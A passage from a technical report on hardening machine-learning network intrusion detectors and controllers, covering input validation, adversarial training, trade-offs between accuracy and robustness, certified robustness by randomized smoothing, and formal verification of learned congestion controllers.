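Error messages can also help an attacker. Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, surveyed 30 practitioners about a set of safeguards that included input validation. Some objected to telling a sender that the system had recognized an attack, and preferred to return a general error and keep the details in an internal log. This is sensible, but it wouldn't stop NetMasquerade, which requires no feedback beyond whether its traffic got through.

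### What checking costs

Every check takes time. A check that adds 0.1 milliseconds per packet on the same core would slow Kitsune on a Raspberry Pi from about 5,400 packets a second to about 3,500. Comparing readings from several sensors also means waiting for the slowest one, which could be a problem in a cellular control loop that may have only 10 milliseconds to complete.

More seriously, checks can reject true readings in an emergency. Suppose a pipe bursts between the tank and its outflow meter, and 10 cubic metres an hour escape. The level falls by about 10 centimetres a minute, while the level calculated from the flow meters still rises slowly. A validator that discards the measured level as impossible and repeats the last accepted reading would show a steady level while the tank empties. When readings are physically inconsistent, the validator should therefore raise an alarm and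 leave the original reading visible to operators. Range limits should be based on what the equipment can do, not on the highest and lowest values in the training data. Otherwise, the validator could treat the first start of a standby pump as an invalid input. Statistical detectors of unusual inputs can also reject valid readings that differ from the training data.

Validation also adds code that reads untrusted data, and attackers can target that code. Meng and colleagues tested seven implementations of four industrial protocols and found 24 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Eight were memory-safety flaws, and the other 16 were logic errors. One server, for example, would wait indefinitely for the rest of an incomplete message, so an attacker could tie it up by sending many incomplete messages. Intrusion detectors have also had serious flaws, and Aubard and colleagues point out that an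 attacker could trigger them with overlapping packets.

Operators can limit this risk by reusing a well-tested parser and isolating it from the rest of the system. The electricity-grid monitor in *Tracking Real-time Anomalies in Cyber-Physical Systems Through Dynamic Behavioral Analysis* runs each protocol's parser in a separate container. Its designers did this for speed, but a properly restricted container also limits what an attacker can reach through a faulty parser.

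Practitioners disagree about the value of input validation. In the survey by Abdelkader and colleagues, 43.3 percent agreed that it was essential and the other 56.7 percent strongly disagreed. After seeing an example of the safeguards at work, 70 percent agreed that input validation was effective, but they may not have changed their minds, because a check can be effective without being essential. The question also gave image size and contrast as examples of what to validate, and 76.7 percent of the same people considered it crucial to check inputs for security violations. The researchers recruited volunteers through contacts, online platforms and mailing lists, so the answers are weak evidence of what engineers in water plants or mobile networks think.

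## What does adversarial training gain, and what does it cost?

A password-guessing attack that runs a quarter slower than usual still consists of valid packets with consistent statistics, so it passes every input check and reaches the model. Adversarial training is meant to make the model itself harder to fool. Developers alter training inputs until the model misclassifies them, then train it on the altered inputs with the correct labels.

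Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form, which puts the attacker's problem inside the developer's:

minimise over w the average of [ max L(f(x + d), y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ e ]

Here w is the weights of the model f, and the average is taken over the training data. The part in brackets is the evasion attack from the toy NIDS example. The developer looks for weights that keep the loss low after the worst change within the budget e. If e is zero, the formula describes ordinary training.

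### One training step

For a neural network, finding the worst change exactly is usually too slow. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by taking K small steps in the direction that raises the loss. After each step, it moves any feature outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range. As an example, we can apply PGD to the malicious connection at (0.6, 0.5), with e = 0.1, K = 3 and a step size of 0.04.

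1. Start at a random point within the budget, say d = (0.02, −0.05).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss. Lowering either feature raises the loss, so subtract 0.04 from both, which gives (−0.02, −0.09).
3. Repeat. The result, (−0.06, −0.13), exceeds the budget in the second feature, so it becomes (−0.06, −0.10).
4. The third step ends at (−0.10, −0.10). The altered connection, at (0.5, 0.4), has z = −0.2, and the NIDS misses it.
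5. Update the weights using the altered connection and its correct label, "malicious". With a learning rate of 0.5, z = 4x₁ + 2x₂ − 3 becomes z = 4.137x₁ + 2.110x₂ − 2.725.

The altered connection now has z = 0.19, so the alert returns. But suppose a harmless connection has the features (0.5, 0.45). The update raises its z from −0.1 to 0.29, which causes a false alarm. A real training step averages over a batch of connections, and the harmless ones would push the weights back. Where harmless and altered malicious traffic overlap, though, no set of weights classifies both correctly.

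Standard adversarial training alters every training input, including harmless ones. An intruder rarely has a reason to make harmless traffic look malicious, except perhaps to overwhelm the analysts, so altering only the malicious flows fits most threat models better. However, it also makes the model more prone to false alarms than altering every input does.

### What the attack steps cost

Each PGD step takes one forward pass through the network to compute the output and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The weight update takes another pair. Training with K attack steps therefore takes K + 1 pairs of passes per batch, while ordinary training takes one, so ten steps multiply the computation by about eleven.

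Adversarial training can add less time than the number of attack steps suggests. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (Nasir, Javed and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 minutes per pass through the training data for an ordinary network and 2.8 minutes for one trained against a ten-step attack. The networks were tiny, so loading data and other fixed work probably took much of the time. The ordinary network also had twice as many units in each layer, which favors adversarial training in the comparison. Both networks took 0.8 milliseconds to classify traffic.

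Computing time is a minor objection to adversarial training for detectors of this size. The slowest network in elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, trained in 37 seconds, so training that took eleven times as long would still finish in under seven minutes. The loss of accuracy on ordinary traffic is harder to fix with faster hardware.

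### A case where accuracy and robustness conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed an artificial task in which the conflict between robustness and accuracy can be calculated. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95 percent of the time and −y otherwise. Another 100 weak features each have mean 0.3y and variance 1.

A single weak feature has the right sign only about 62 percent of the time, but the average of the weak features gives the correct label 99.87 percent of the time. The average has a mean of 0.3y and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. Ordinary training will therefore rely on the weak features.

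If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.6, shifting each weak feature by the full amount against the label moves the mean of their average to −0.3y. A model that uses the average is then right only 0.13 percent of the time. The attacker can move the strong feature from 1 to 0.4, or from −1 to −0.4, but can't change its sign, so a model that uses only that feature is still right 95 percent of the time.

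This limit applies however the model combines the features. To exceed 95 percent accuracy on clean data, a model has to predict against the strong feature when the weak ones point the other way, and the attacker can make them do so every time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, with these numbers, robust accuracy can't exceed 19 times the clean error rate, so a model with 99 percent clean accuracy can have at most 19 percent robust accuracy.

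This result depends on the attacker being able to shift all 100 weak features. If the attacker can shift only 20, the average falls to 0.18y, which still gives the right label 96.4 percent of the time, more often than the strong feature alone. Training against an attacker who can shift all 100 would teach the model to ignore information that the real attacker can't corrupt.

### Choosing the balance

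TRADES, a method from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, makes the balance an explicit setting. For each training input, it minimises

L(f(x), y) + β × max D(f(x), f(x + d)) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ e

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input. In the second term, D measures how much the model's output probabilities change when the input changes (in practice, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For the toy NIDS before its update, the first term is 0.51. The attack lowers the probability of malice from 0.60 to 0.45, which makes D about 0.044. The total is 0.56 with β = 1 and 0.78 with β = 6, so the larger β penalizes changes in the output much more heavily.

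On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues raised β from 1 to 6. Accuracy under their attack rose from 49.1 to 56.6 percent, and clean accuracy fell from 88.6 to 84.9 percent. The second term doesn't use the label, which could be useful in networks, where unlabeled traffic is plentiful and labels are expensive.

Accuracy and robustness may not have to conflict on real data. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between images of different classes and found that they were more than twice the usual attack budget, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. They attribute the observed trade-off to training methods that either fail to find this classifier or don't generalize well. Their argument doesn't apply to the task of Tsipras and colleagues, because the classes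 in that task overlap.

Flows with conflicting labels can have identical features. One cleaned version of CICIDS2017 had to drop such flows, because no model could have classified them all correctly, even without an attacker. Before training, developers can measure the distance from each malicious flow to the nearest harmless one. If many pairs are closer than 2e, they should expect to lose clean accuracy.

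### Why image scores say little about traffic

Adversarial robustness remains unsolved even on CIFAR-10, where researchers have worked on it for years. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached about 74 percent robust accuracy against changes of at most 3 percent per pixel, with clean accuracy near 94 percent. This was still the leading result on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, in 2025. They predict that robust accuracy will plateau near 90 percent, as human accuracy does, because some altered images no longer look like their original class.

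The 74 percent can't be used to predict results for a NIDS, because a sender can't set features one by one the way someone tampering with an image can set pixels. CIFAR-10's classes are also equally common, so its scores don't reflect the false-alarm problem. The excuse about unrecognizable images doesn't apply to network traffic either, because a flow that can still be used to guess passwords is malicious however odd its statistics look.

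### Results on traffic features

Nasir and colleagues tested a variant called layer-wise regularization. During training, they measured how much each hidden layer's activity changed when PGD altered the input, and added those changes to the loss with a learned weight for each layer. They trained and tested on UNSW-NB15, a 2015 intrusion dataset, with a final perturbation budget of 0.3 standard deviations per feature. The table gives accuracy in percent.

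| Training | No attack | One-step attack | Ten-step PGD | Attack transferred from another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 15.3 |
| Adversarial | 94.9 | 27.0 | 28.7 | 38.3 |
| Adversarial, layer-wise | 95.0 | 31.5 | 33.2 | 42.5 |

Adversarial training improved robustness without lowering clean accuracy, but the detector still performs poorly under attack. The best model here scores 33 percent under PGD, while a program that ignored the traffic and always gave the more common of the two labels would score at least 50 percent under any attack.

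The true figure is probably lower still. This version of PGD takes ten steps of 0.01, so it can move a feature by at most 0.1 from its random starting point, although the budget is 0.3. That would explain why the one-step attack, which moves each feature by the full 0.3, did more damage to both hardened models.

The cause of the improvement of about 4.5 points over plain adversarial training is also unclear. Nasir and colleagues mainly credit the layer weights, which started at 1 and ended near −19. They interpret these values as stronger regularization, but that is hard to reconcile with their formula, in which a negative weight turns the penalty into a reward for larger changes in the hidden layers.

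Alatawi (2026) reports a much better figure in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, using 6.3 million flow records covering 20 kinds of attack. Alatawi altered the malicious records with eight standard adversarial attack methods to fool one neural network, then tested fifteen detectors on them. On average, the detectors caught 87 percent of malicious records in clean data but 67 percent in a test set that included altered ones. An adversarially trained ensemble of decision trees reduced the average attack success rate from 0.41 to 0.03.

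The same eight methods produced the altered records for both training and testing. The ensemble classified records as "normal", "attack" or "adversarial", and a second model was used to identify the method behind each adversarial record. If the method can be identified from the record, the methods leave recognizable traces, and the ensemble may have learned those traces without becoming harder to fool in general. All the altered records targeted the original neural network, so the ensemble was not attacked directly. Alatawi limits the claim to this transfer setting and describes the study as a test of features, not of attacks that someone could send as packets.

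### Training on the attacks that arrive

Developers also need adversarial examples that resemble real attacks. *Introducing Adaptive Continuous Adversarial Training (ACAT) to Enhance ML Robustness* (elShehaby, Kotha and Matrawy, 2024) describes a way to collect them from attackers' own inputs. A separate detector searches past inputs for signs of tampering, and the main model periodically retrains on what the detector finds. Because the search happens offline, it doesn't slow the main model. Classifying 10,000 messages took 12.6 seconds, compared with 41.7 seconds when the detector ran on every message as it arrived.

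The published numbers concern spam e-mail. An attack program replaced words with synonyms, guided only by the filter's responses. The attack was realizable because a spammer could send the resulting messages, though it assumes the spammer can query the filter. On a test set that included altered messages, the filter's accuracy rose from 69.7 percent to 88.0 percent after three retraining sessions.

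Those sessions used elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data, so that the model doesn't forget its original task. Accuracy on the original training messages stayed at about 99.6 percent. Fine-tuning without the penalty reached 96.4 percent on the altered test messages, but accuracy on the original messages fell as low as 97.8 percent. elShehaby and colleagues call the difference between the two methods on altered messages insignificant, but it looks significant given their averages and spreads over five runs. This seems to be another case of trading clean accuracy for robustness.

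Two weaknesses would matter more on a network. First, the tampering detector wrongly flagged 7 percent of normal messages, so if one message in 100 were altered, about seven-eighths of the messages it collected for retraining would be normal. Second, attackers supply part of the training data, so a patient attacker could poison it. The letter reports no tests of new attacks against the retrained filter.

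In 2025, the group presented a version for network intrusion detection systems (NIDS). Its results are in feature space (Matrawy, 2025, *Using Machine Learning in Network Security*, slides), so the spam experiment remains the more realistic of the two.

### Would a simpler model do as well?

In *No-Defense Defense*, elShehaby and Matrawy asked whether design choices could replace adversarial training. They tested about 2,200 configurations on a corrected version of the 2018 successor to CICIDS2017. The neural networks had one to five hidden layers, 12 to 123 input features, and one of three activation functions. The attacker knew each model fully and altered its input features directly, using a one-step attack and two multi-step attacks, one of them PGD.

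Deeper networks were easier to fool on average. So were networks with more features, although those with 12 features were sometimes easier to fool than those with 30. The best design had one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for any negative input. Attacks with a budget of 0.5 succeeded against this undefended model less than 30 percent of the time. They succeeded more than 50 percent of the time against adversarially trained ReLU networks with four layers and all 123 features, and more than 60 percent of the time against those with five layers and the same features.

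The comparison changes the depth, the number of features and the training method at once, so it doesn't show that the simple design beats adversarial training. The paper doesn't include an adversarially trained network with one layer and 30 features, which might well have beaten both.

elShehaby and Matrawy also explain ReLU's advantage by gradient masking, saying that its zero derivatives make it harder for an attack to find a direction. If they are right, part of the measured robustness would vanish against an attacker who doesn't need the gradient. They used only gradient-based attacks, so the experiment can't tell how large that part is.

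*Designing Robust Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Networks* reports near-perfect detection of unaltered traffic and no performance penalty, but the design does lose a little accuracy. The one-layer network with 30 features was 99.94 percent accurate, while the five-layer network's accuracy rounded to 100.00 percent. On a million flows, the one-layer network would make about 600 mistakes and the five-layer network at most 50.

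Removing features is still a sensible first step and takes almost no effort to try. It would make more sense to choose which ones to remove based on what the attacker can change. The paper ranked features by how well each separated the classes, but a feature can separate them very well and still be trivial for a sender to alter.

### The wrong changes

All of this network evidence comes from altered feature vectors. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* warned in 2020 that feature-space attacks are impractical because it is difficult to turn the altered features back into traffic. Matrawy's slides give examples from the group's own tests. One attack changed the destination port from 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, to 442, which a firewall would probably block. Another produced a UDP packet with TCP flags. A model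 trained on such records uses part of its capacity to learn attacks that nobody can carry out.

Meanwhile, the training may not include the changes that an attacker would make. In the ten-packet example, two extra packets moved the mean packet size by 0.14 and the largest packet by 0.87. Both changes exceed 0.1, so training with e = 0.1 does not cover the altered flow, and the model would catch it only by chance. The same is true of slowing the toy connection by a quarter.

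Raising e to 0.87 would cover the two packets, but it would also let nearly any flow turn into nearly any other, and the model could only be robust by giving almost all traffic the same label. The attacker's real options form a thin, irregular set of points in feature space, so a box large enough to contain them would mostly contain harmless or impossible traffic.

Training on unrealistic adversarial examples can help protect a model against realistic attacks. In *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) compared it with training on realistic examples for text, botnet and malware detection. Depending on the task, unrealistic examples protected about as well as realistic ones or brought only a limited improvement. Developers therefore have to test the hardened model with realistic attacks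 to find out how much the training helped.

The mismatch mostly disappears when the attacker can write the model's inputs directly, as a malicious xApp can. Feature-space training suits that threat, but the black-box attacks still evaded the jamming detector after this training by making larger changes to its inputs.

### Training on altered traffic

The obvious fix is to search among the changes a sender can make. For each malicious flow, the developers generate permitted edits, recompute the features, and train on the version the model rates most likely to be benign. Suppose the intruder can add up to two packets of 100, 700 or 1,400 bytes and slow the flow by 0, 25 or 50 percent. There are ten ways to add packets (none, three single packets or six pairs) and three speeds, which makes 30 candidates per flow.

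The features must come from the same software that the deployed detector uses. elShehaby and Matrawy point out that a change must survive both preprocessing and feature extraction, so a training pipeline that skips, say, a rounding step would produce examples the detector never receives.

This search can miss the worst case, because real attackers have far more than 30 options. The edited attacks also need testing on a live target to confirm that they still work, because recorded data doesn't show how the victim would have replied to a slower or padded flow.

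The closest test so far is NetGuise's retraining experiment, in which four rounds of training on disguised traffic nearly halved the success rate of an attacker who adapted each time. This is stronger evidence than any of the feature-space results above, but the classifier was still far from robust. The size of the gain for a NIDS is still unknown, because the attacker was disguising one application as another and saw all 30 packets in advance, which favored the attack.

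Adversarial training takes less computation if it uses random edits, because adding randomly padded and delayed copies of malicious flows to the training data requires no search. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, researchers looking for evidence in 2022 found no attacker who had used gradients to evade an intrusion detector, and the most practical attacks are blind changes such as random padding. Training on random edits won't stop an attack like NetMasquerade, whose changes are far more effective than random ones.

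### Three times the alarms

Clean accuracy is a poor basis for deciding whether the drawbacks of adversarial training are acceptable. Suppose that adversarial training raises the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.3 percent on the network with a million flows a day, ten of them malicious. Accuracy would drop from 99.9 to 99.7 percent, which many researchers would call negligible. But operators would get 3,000 false alarms a day instead of 1,000, and at five minutes each, checking them would take 250 hours a day instead of about 83.

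The benefit to operators depends on how often attackers alter their traffic. Suppose one of the ten daily attacks is altered, and the hardened model catches 90 percent of such attacks where the old one caught half. The operators then catch an extra 0.4 attacks a day but get 2,000 extra false alarms, or 5,000 for each extra attack caught. If all ten attacks were altered, there would be 500 extra false alarms for each extra attack caught.

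Developers can also raise the hardened model's alert threshold until its false-alarm rate is back at 0.1 percent. The higher threshold will remove some of the gain against altered traffic and may also reduce ordinary detection. Developers can see what adversarial training has added by comparing both models at the same false-alarm rate, but not by comparing their accuracy alone.

The trade-off is different for the jamming detector. A false alarm briefly reduces capacity but takes no analyst's time, while a missed jammer can disrupt the connection, so an operator might reasonably accept many more false alarms.

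### When to use it

Adversarial training is worth trying under these conditions:

- The threat model includes an attacker who can alter the model's inputs, and access controls or input checks can't prevent it. Restricting who may write to a shared database is cheaper than hardening every model that reads from it.
- The developers can generate the changes that this attacker could make. For a NIDS that means edited packets, and for a falsified sensor it can mean altered readings.
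- A new attack, designed for the hardened model and using methods absent from its training, succeeds clearly less often than against the old model at the same false-alarm rate.
- The operators can handle the alarms that remain, and the developers have time to repeat the test after each retraining.

Developers should leave out adversarial training if they can only train on feature changes that no sender could produce and have no realistic attack to test the result with. They should also leave it out if the detector already raises more alarms than its analysts can read. In that case, their effort is better spent removing features that a sender can easily manipulate or running a second detector that uses different information.

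## Can robustness be proved?

A detector that passes every test may still fail against an attack nobody tried. A certificate is meant to rule this out. It is a proof that a model's output can't change, or can't leave an acceptable range, for any input in a stated set.

In the toy NIDS, the malicious connection at (0.6, 0.5) has z = 0.4, and lowering both features by e lowers z by 6e. This proves that no change smaller than 0.4/6 (about 0.067) per feature can remove the alert.

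This certificate covers only one model. After the training step in the adversarial training example, the limit for the same connection is 0.13. Each later retraining requires a new proof. Even a different random seed can greatly change certified robustness, according to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026).

The certificate also proves only that the alert stays on, not that it is correct. A model that labels all traffic benign would be certified as robust on every input, because no change to the input changes its output.

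Finally, it covers one set of changes. Slowing the connection by a quarter is outside the certified limit and still removes the alert.

### Proof by majority vote

Neural networks rarely allow a one-line proof. Randomized smoothing avoids analyzing the network at all. It makes many copies of an input, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs the model on all of them and outputs the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, no change shorter than R can overturn the majority:

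R = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With s = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is about 0.32.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the two answers. If 90 percent of the noisy copies fall on one side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations away from the input, so shifting the input by less than that leaves most copies on the same side. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, and the original network may still change its answer.

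Developers have to estimate p by sampling, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, developers who accept a 0.1 percent risk of error can claim only that p is at least 0.9993. With s = 0.25, R then can't exceed 0.80. More noise allows a larger radius, but only if the model can still classify the noisier copies.

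R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared feature changes. An attacker who changes 100 features equally can therefore move each by only 0.032 before reaching 0.32. An attacker who changes one feature can use the whole distance, and what that means depends on the feature's scale:

- Mean packet size, divided by 1,500 bytes, can move by 480 bytes.
- Suppose developers scale connection duration so that the longest connection in the training data, ten hours, equals 1. The certified change is then more than three hours, though most connections may last seconds.
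- A yes/no flag moves by 1 when it flips, so the certificate doesn't cover a flip.

The noise has the same problem. On that duration scale, s = 0.25 means a standard deviation of two and a half hours, which hides the difference between a two-second connection and a two-minute one.

### Noise that fits traffic

*BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives each feature its own amount of noise. The simpler of its two versions multiplies standard noise by a weight wᵢ for feature i, and the certified change in that feature becomes wᵢ × Φ⁻¹(p). With p = 0.9, a weight of 0.02 on duration gives a limit of 0.026, or about 15 minutes on the ten-hour scale, while a weight of 0.4 on mean packet size gives 0.51, or about 770 bytes. An attacker can't use both limits in full at once, because the changes share one budget.

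BARS learns the weights from the detector without changing it. If the detector misclassifies a noisy copy, training pulls the noise back towards the correct side of the boundary. If it classifies the copy correctly, training pushes the noise outwards. The noise therefore ends up close to the boundary in many directions. BARS then increases the overall scale from zero until the average radius stops growing. A more general version also changes the shape of the noise distribution.

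Wang and colleagues compared methods on Kitsune, using the Mirai recording. The table gives each method's average certified radius and time for 1,000 packets on a server with a graphics card. The three CROWN methods analyze the network's layers instead of sampling.

| Method | Average radius | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 0.28 | 194 s |
| β-CROWN | 0.29 | 10,055 s |
| α-CROWN | 0.30 | 14,122 s |
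| Smoothing, equal noise | 0.20 | 13 s |
| BARS, simpler version | 0.34 | 14 s |
| BARS, general version | 0.42 | 20 s |

BARS is faster partly because the CROWN methods had to run 100 times with different limits to find the radius. But BARS still takes 20 milliseconds per packet, about 100 times as long as Kitsune itself needs on a Raspberry Pi, so an operator could certify a sample of the traffic but not every packet.

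A BARS radius averages the limits over all features, so a generous limit on a feature that no attacker can change increases it. For Kitsune, Wang and colleagues certified only packets that the detector considers benign, reasoning that anomalous traffic lies far from the boundary. The 0.42 therefore measures how hard it is to make harmless traffic raise an alarm, whereas an intruder wants malicious traffic to go undetected. They did certify malicious traffic for ACID, a system that sorts flows into known classes, and the average radius ranged from 0.15 to 0.51 for three kinds of attack.

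They also used a small radius to flag possible evasions, since malicious flows that have only just crossed into the benign class should have small radii. On botnet flows altered in feature space, this check caught every evasion, and about 95 percent of its alarms were correct. An attacker who knew about the check could try to push the flows further into the benign class.

### Certifying packets

Inserted packets can move a flow's features far beyond the distance that BARS certifies, which is how NetMasquerade evaded it. A proof can instead cover a set number of inserted packets. In a simple scheme, each vote uses features computed from a random sample of the flow's packets, where each packet has a 10 percent chance of being kept. If an attacker inserts two packets, 81 percent of the votes (0.9 × 0.9) include neither. If "malicious" originally had 90 percent of the votes, it keeps at least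 0.81 × 0.9, or 73 percent, whatever the inserted packets contain. It keeps its majority with up to five inserted packets. But the model must recognize an attack from about a tenth of its packets, and for a ten-packet flow, 35 percent of the votes would have no packets at all.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed a more complete method, *CertTA*, whose random copies imitate padding, delays and inserted dummy packets together. They report much stronger guarantees than earlier methods against three categories of attack, on six traffic-analysis models and two datasets. An attacker can combine these changes, and separate proofs of robustness to two inserted packets and to 50 milliseconds of delay don't prove robustness to both at once. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, address the same problem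 for models in general, with one certificate for discrete and continuous changes.

In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) adds noise only to features that a remote attacker can directly modify, which matches the attacker better than adding noise to every feature. The detectors are based on large language models, so the work also extends smoothing to much larger networks than Kitsune's. Smoothing worked poorly on models trained without noise, with a certified accuracy of 14 to 33 percent in three of four combinations of model and dataset, so Li adds the same noise during fine-tuning. However, if padding also changes a feature that the proof holds fixed, the certificate does not cover the altered flow.

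Limits in traffic space are better for a NIDS because an operator can compare a limit such as "five inserted packets" with what an intruder could do. A certificate with that limit gives no guarantee against an intruder who inserts more than five. If a malicious xApp writes features directly, a certificate in feature space already describes the kind of change it makes.

### Bounds through a small network

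Bound propagation proves things by tracking ranges through the network's layers. Take a NIDS with the same two inputs and two hidden ReLU units:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- z = h₁ − h₂ − 0.15, with an alert if z is positive

For the connection at (0.6, 0.5), z is 0.35. If an attacker can change each feature by 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest possible h₁ is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the highest possible h₂ is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The lower bound on z is 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.15 = −0.05, so the proof fails.

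Yet no permitted input removes the alert. The bound was too loose because it combined the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.5, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.7. Splitting the range of x₁ in half fixes this.

| Range of x₁ | h₁ | h₂ | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.3 | −0.05 to 0.65 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.65 |

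Both halves give a positive z, so the alert is now certain. A failed proof is therefore not evidence of a weakness, although a successful one is conclusive. But splitting takes a lot of computation, since halving the range of each of 30 inputs just once produces about a billion boxes.

Methods of this kind also need rules for every type of layer, whereas smoothing needs only the model's outputs. Wang and colleagues couldn't apply any CROWN method to ACID because ACID uses sine functions.

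### Proofs about controllers

A congestion controller makes thousands of decisions in a row, so a proof about one input isn't enough. whiRL, a verification tool for learned controllers, originally searched for bad behavior within a fixed number of steps, so it couldn't rule out later violations.

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents a second version of whiRL that uses k-induction. To prove that Aurora eventually raises its rate on an idle link, whiRL searches for k consecutive decisions, starting from any state, in which Aurora doesn't. If no such sequence exists, none can occur in a run of any length. Otherwise, whiRL increases k and searches again. Nine of Aurora's ten past measurements carry over from each input to the next, which narrows the search.

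Aurora has 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 48 units, or about 1,500 parameters. The researchers ran all the proofs on a six-core desktop computer.

| Controller | What whiRL proved | k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | If conditions stay excellent, it eventually raises the rate | 2 | A few seconds |
| Aurora | If conditions stay poor, it eventually lowers the rate | 5 | About 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve, which picks video resolution | If downloads are slower than playback, it moves off the highest resolution before the video ends | 1 | About 20 minutes |
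| DeepRM, which assigns computing jobs | With a queue of identical jobs, it always prefers starting the second job to waiting | Not used | A few seconds |

The DeepRM proof revealed that the preference holds even when no processor or memory is free, a defect that makes the scheduler try to start a job when it should wait. Earlier work had found individual examples, but the proof showed that this always happens.

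The Aurora results are narrower than they sound. "Poor" means that packets leave the sender at least twice as fast as they arrive while latency stays near its minimum, as on a link with small buffers. With large buffers, latency rises instead, and the proof doesn't apply. "Eventually lowers" requires only one reduction in any five decisions. Four increases of 2.5 percent followed by a tiny cut would meet this requirement, although the rate would rise by about 10 percent overall.

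Another risk is encoding the property incorrectly. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) reports that whiRL's developers made this mistake with a property of Aurora, and that the developers confirmed it. Some requirements can't be encoded at all. *Science of Safe AI* points out that properties about meaning usually can't be written as a formula, and "this flow is guessing passwords" is presumably one of them.

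### Verification inside training

If a proof fails after training, developers may have to start again. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), later renamed Canopy, instead rewards a controller during training for being close to provably robust.

Canopy builds on Orca, in which CUBIC sets the congestion window, the amount of data allowed in transit, and a neural network periodically multiplies it by a factor between ¼ and 4. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units, with more than 65,000 weights between them. Yang and colleagues wanted three properties:

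- If recent queuing delays are all at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, the window doesn't grow.
- If they are all at most 0.25, it doesn't shrink.
- A measurement error of up to 5 percent in the delay changes the window by at most 1 percent.

At each training step, Canopy propagates a range of delays through the neural network and computes what share of the resulting range is acceptable. For example, if the window shouldn't grow and its possible changes range from −6 to +2 packets, the share is 6/8, or 0.75. This gives the controller partial credit, while a yes/no verdict would almost always be "no" early in training. The share makes up a quarter of the total reward, and Orca's usual reward makes up the rest.

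Canopy splits the delay range into five pieces to tighten the bounds. Training then ran almost five times slower than Orca's, at 6.2 epochs a second instead of 29.6. With ten pieces, it was nearly nine times slower.

For evaluation, Yang and colleagues used 50 pieces and counted the steps at which the proof succeeded for all of them. Canopy passed at 50 to 66 percent of steps for the large-delay property, 62 to 71 percent for the small-delay property and 44 to 70 percent for measurement errors. Orca stayed below 5 percent on measurement errors. As ordinary training improved Orca's performance, its verification score on the delay properties fell.

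These percentages are a clear improvement, but they aren't a guarantee for the whole controller. The delay properties remained unproved at a third to a half of steps, though loose bounds may account for some of the failures. Each proof varies only the delay and holds the other inputs at their measured values, so it can't cover situations the test never reached. The network also doesn't set the window alone, because CUBIC keeps adjusting it between the network's decisions.

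### Real queues and clocks

Closed loops are harder to verify. A proof that a controller keeps delay below 50 milliseconds would need a model of the queue, the competing traffic and the operating system's timing, and nobody can model all of these faithfully. Yang and colleagues leave out properties of action sequences because modeling the environment generally requires strong assumptions. Verifying larger networks doesn't remove this difficulty. For billion-parameter models, *LipNeXt* (2026) extends certificates that rely on limiting how sharply a network's output can change, but these cover changes to an input rather than the behavior of a queue.

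Narrow properties of the controller can be proved without a model of the queue. whiRL's proof for excellent conditions covers any measurements within the stated range, however the network produced them. But real timing can push the measurements outside that range. On a link with a latency of 1 millisecond, the processing noise that disrupted Aurora in its tests can double the latency ratio. The measurements then no longer count as excellent, even if the link is idle, and the proof doesn't apply.

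Even where a narrow proof is possible, it may not be the easiest solution. A line of code after the network could stop the window from growing whenever recent delays exceed 0.75, which would enforce Canopy's large-delay property at every decision, not just half to two-thirds of them. The limit on measurement errors is harder to enforce this way, because the code would need the output the network would have given for the correct delay. Proofs and training for provability are more useful for properties like this.

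## How can a running system tell that its model should not be trusted?

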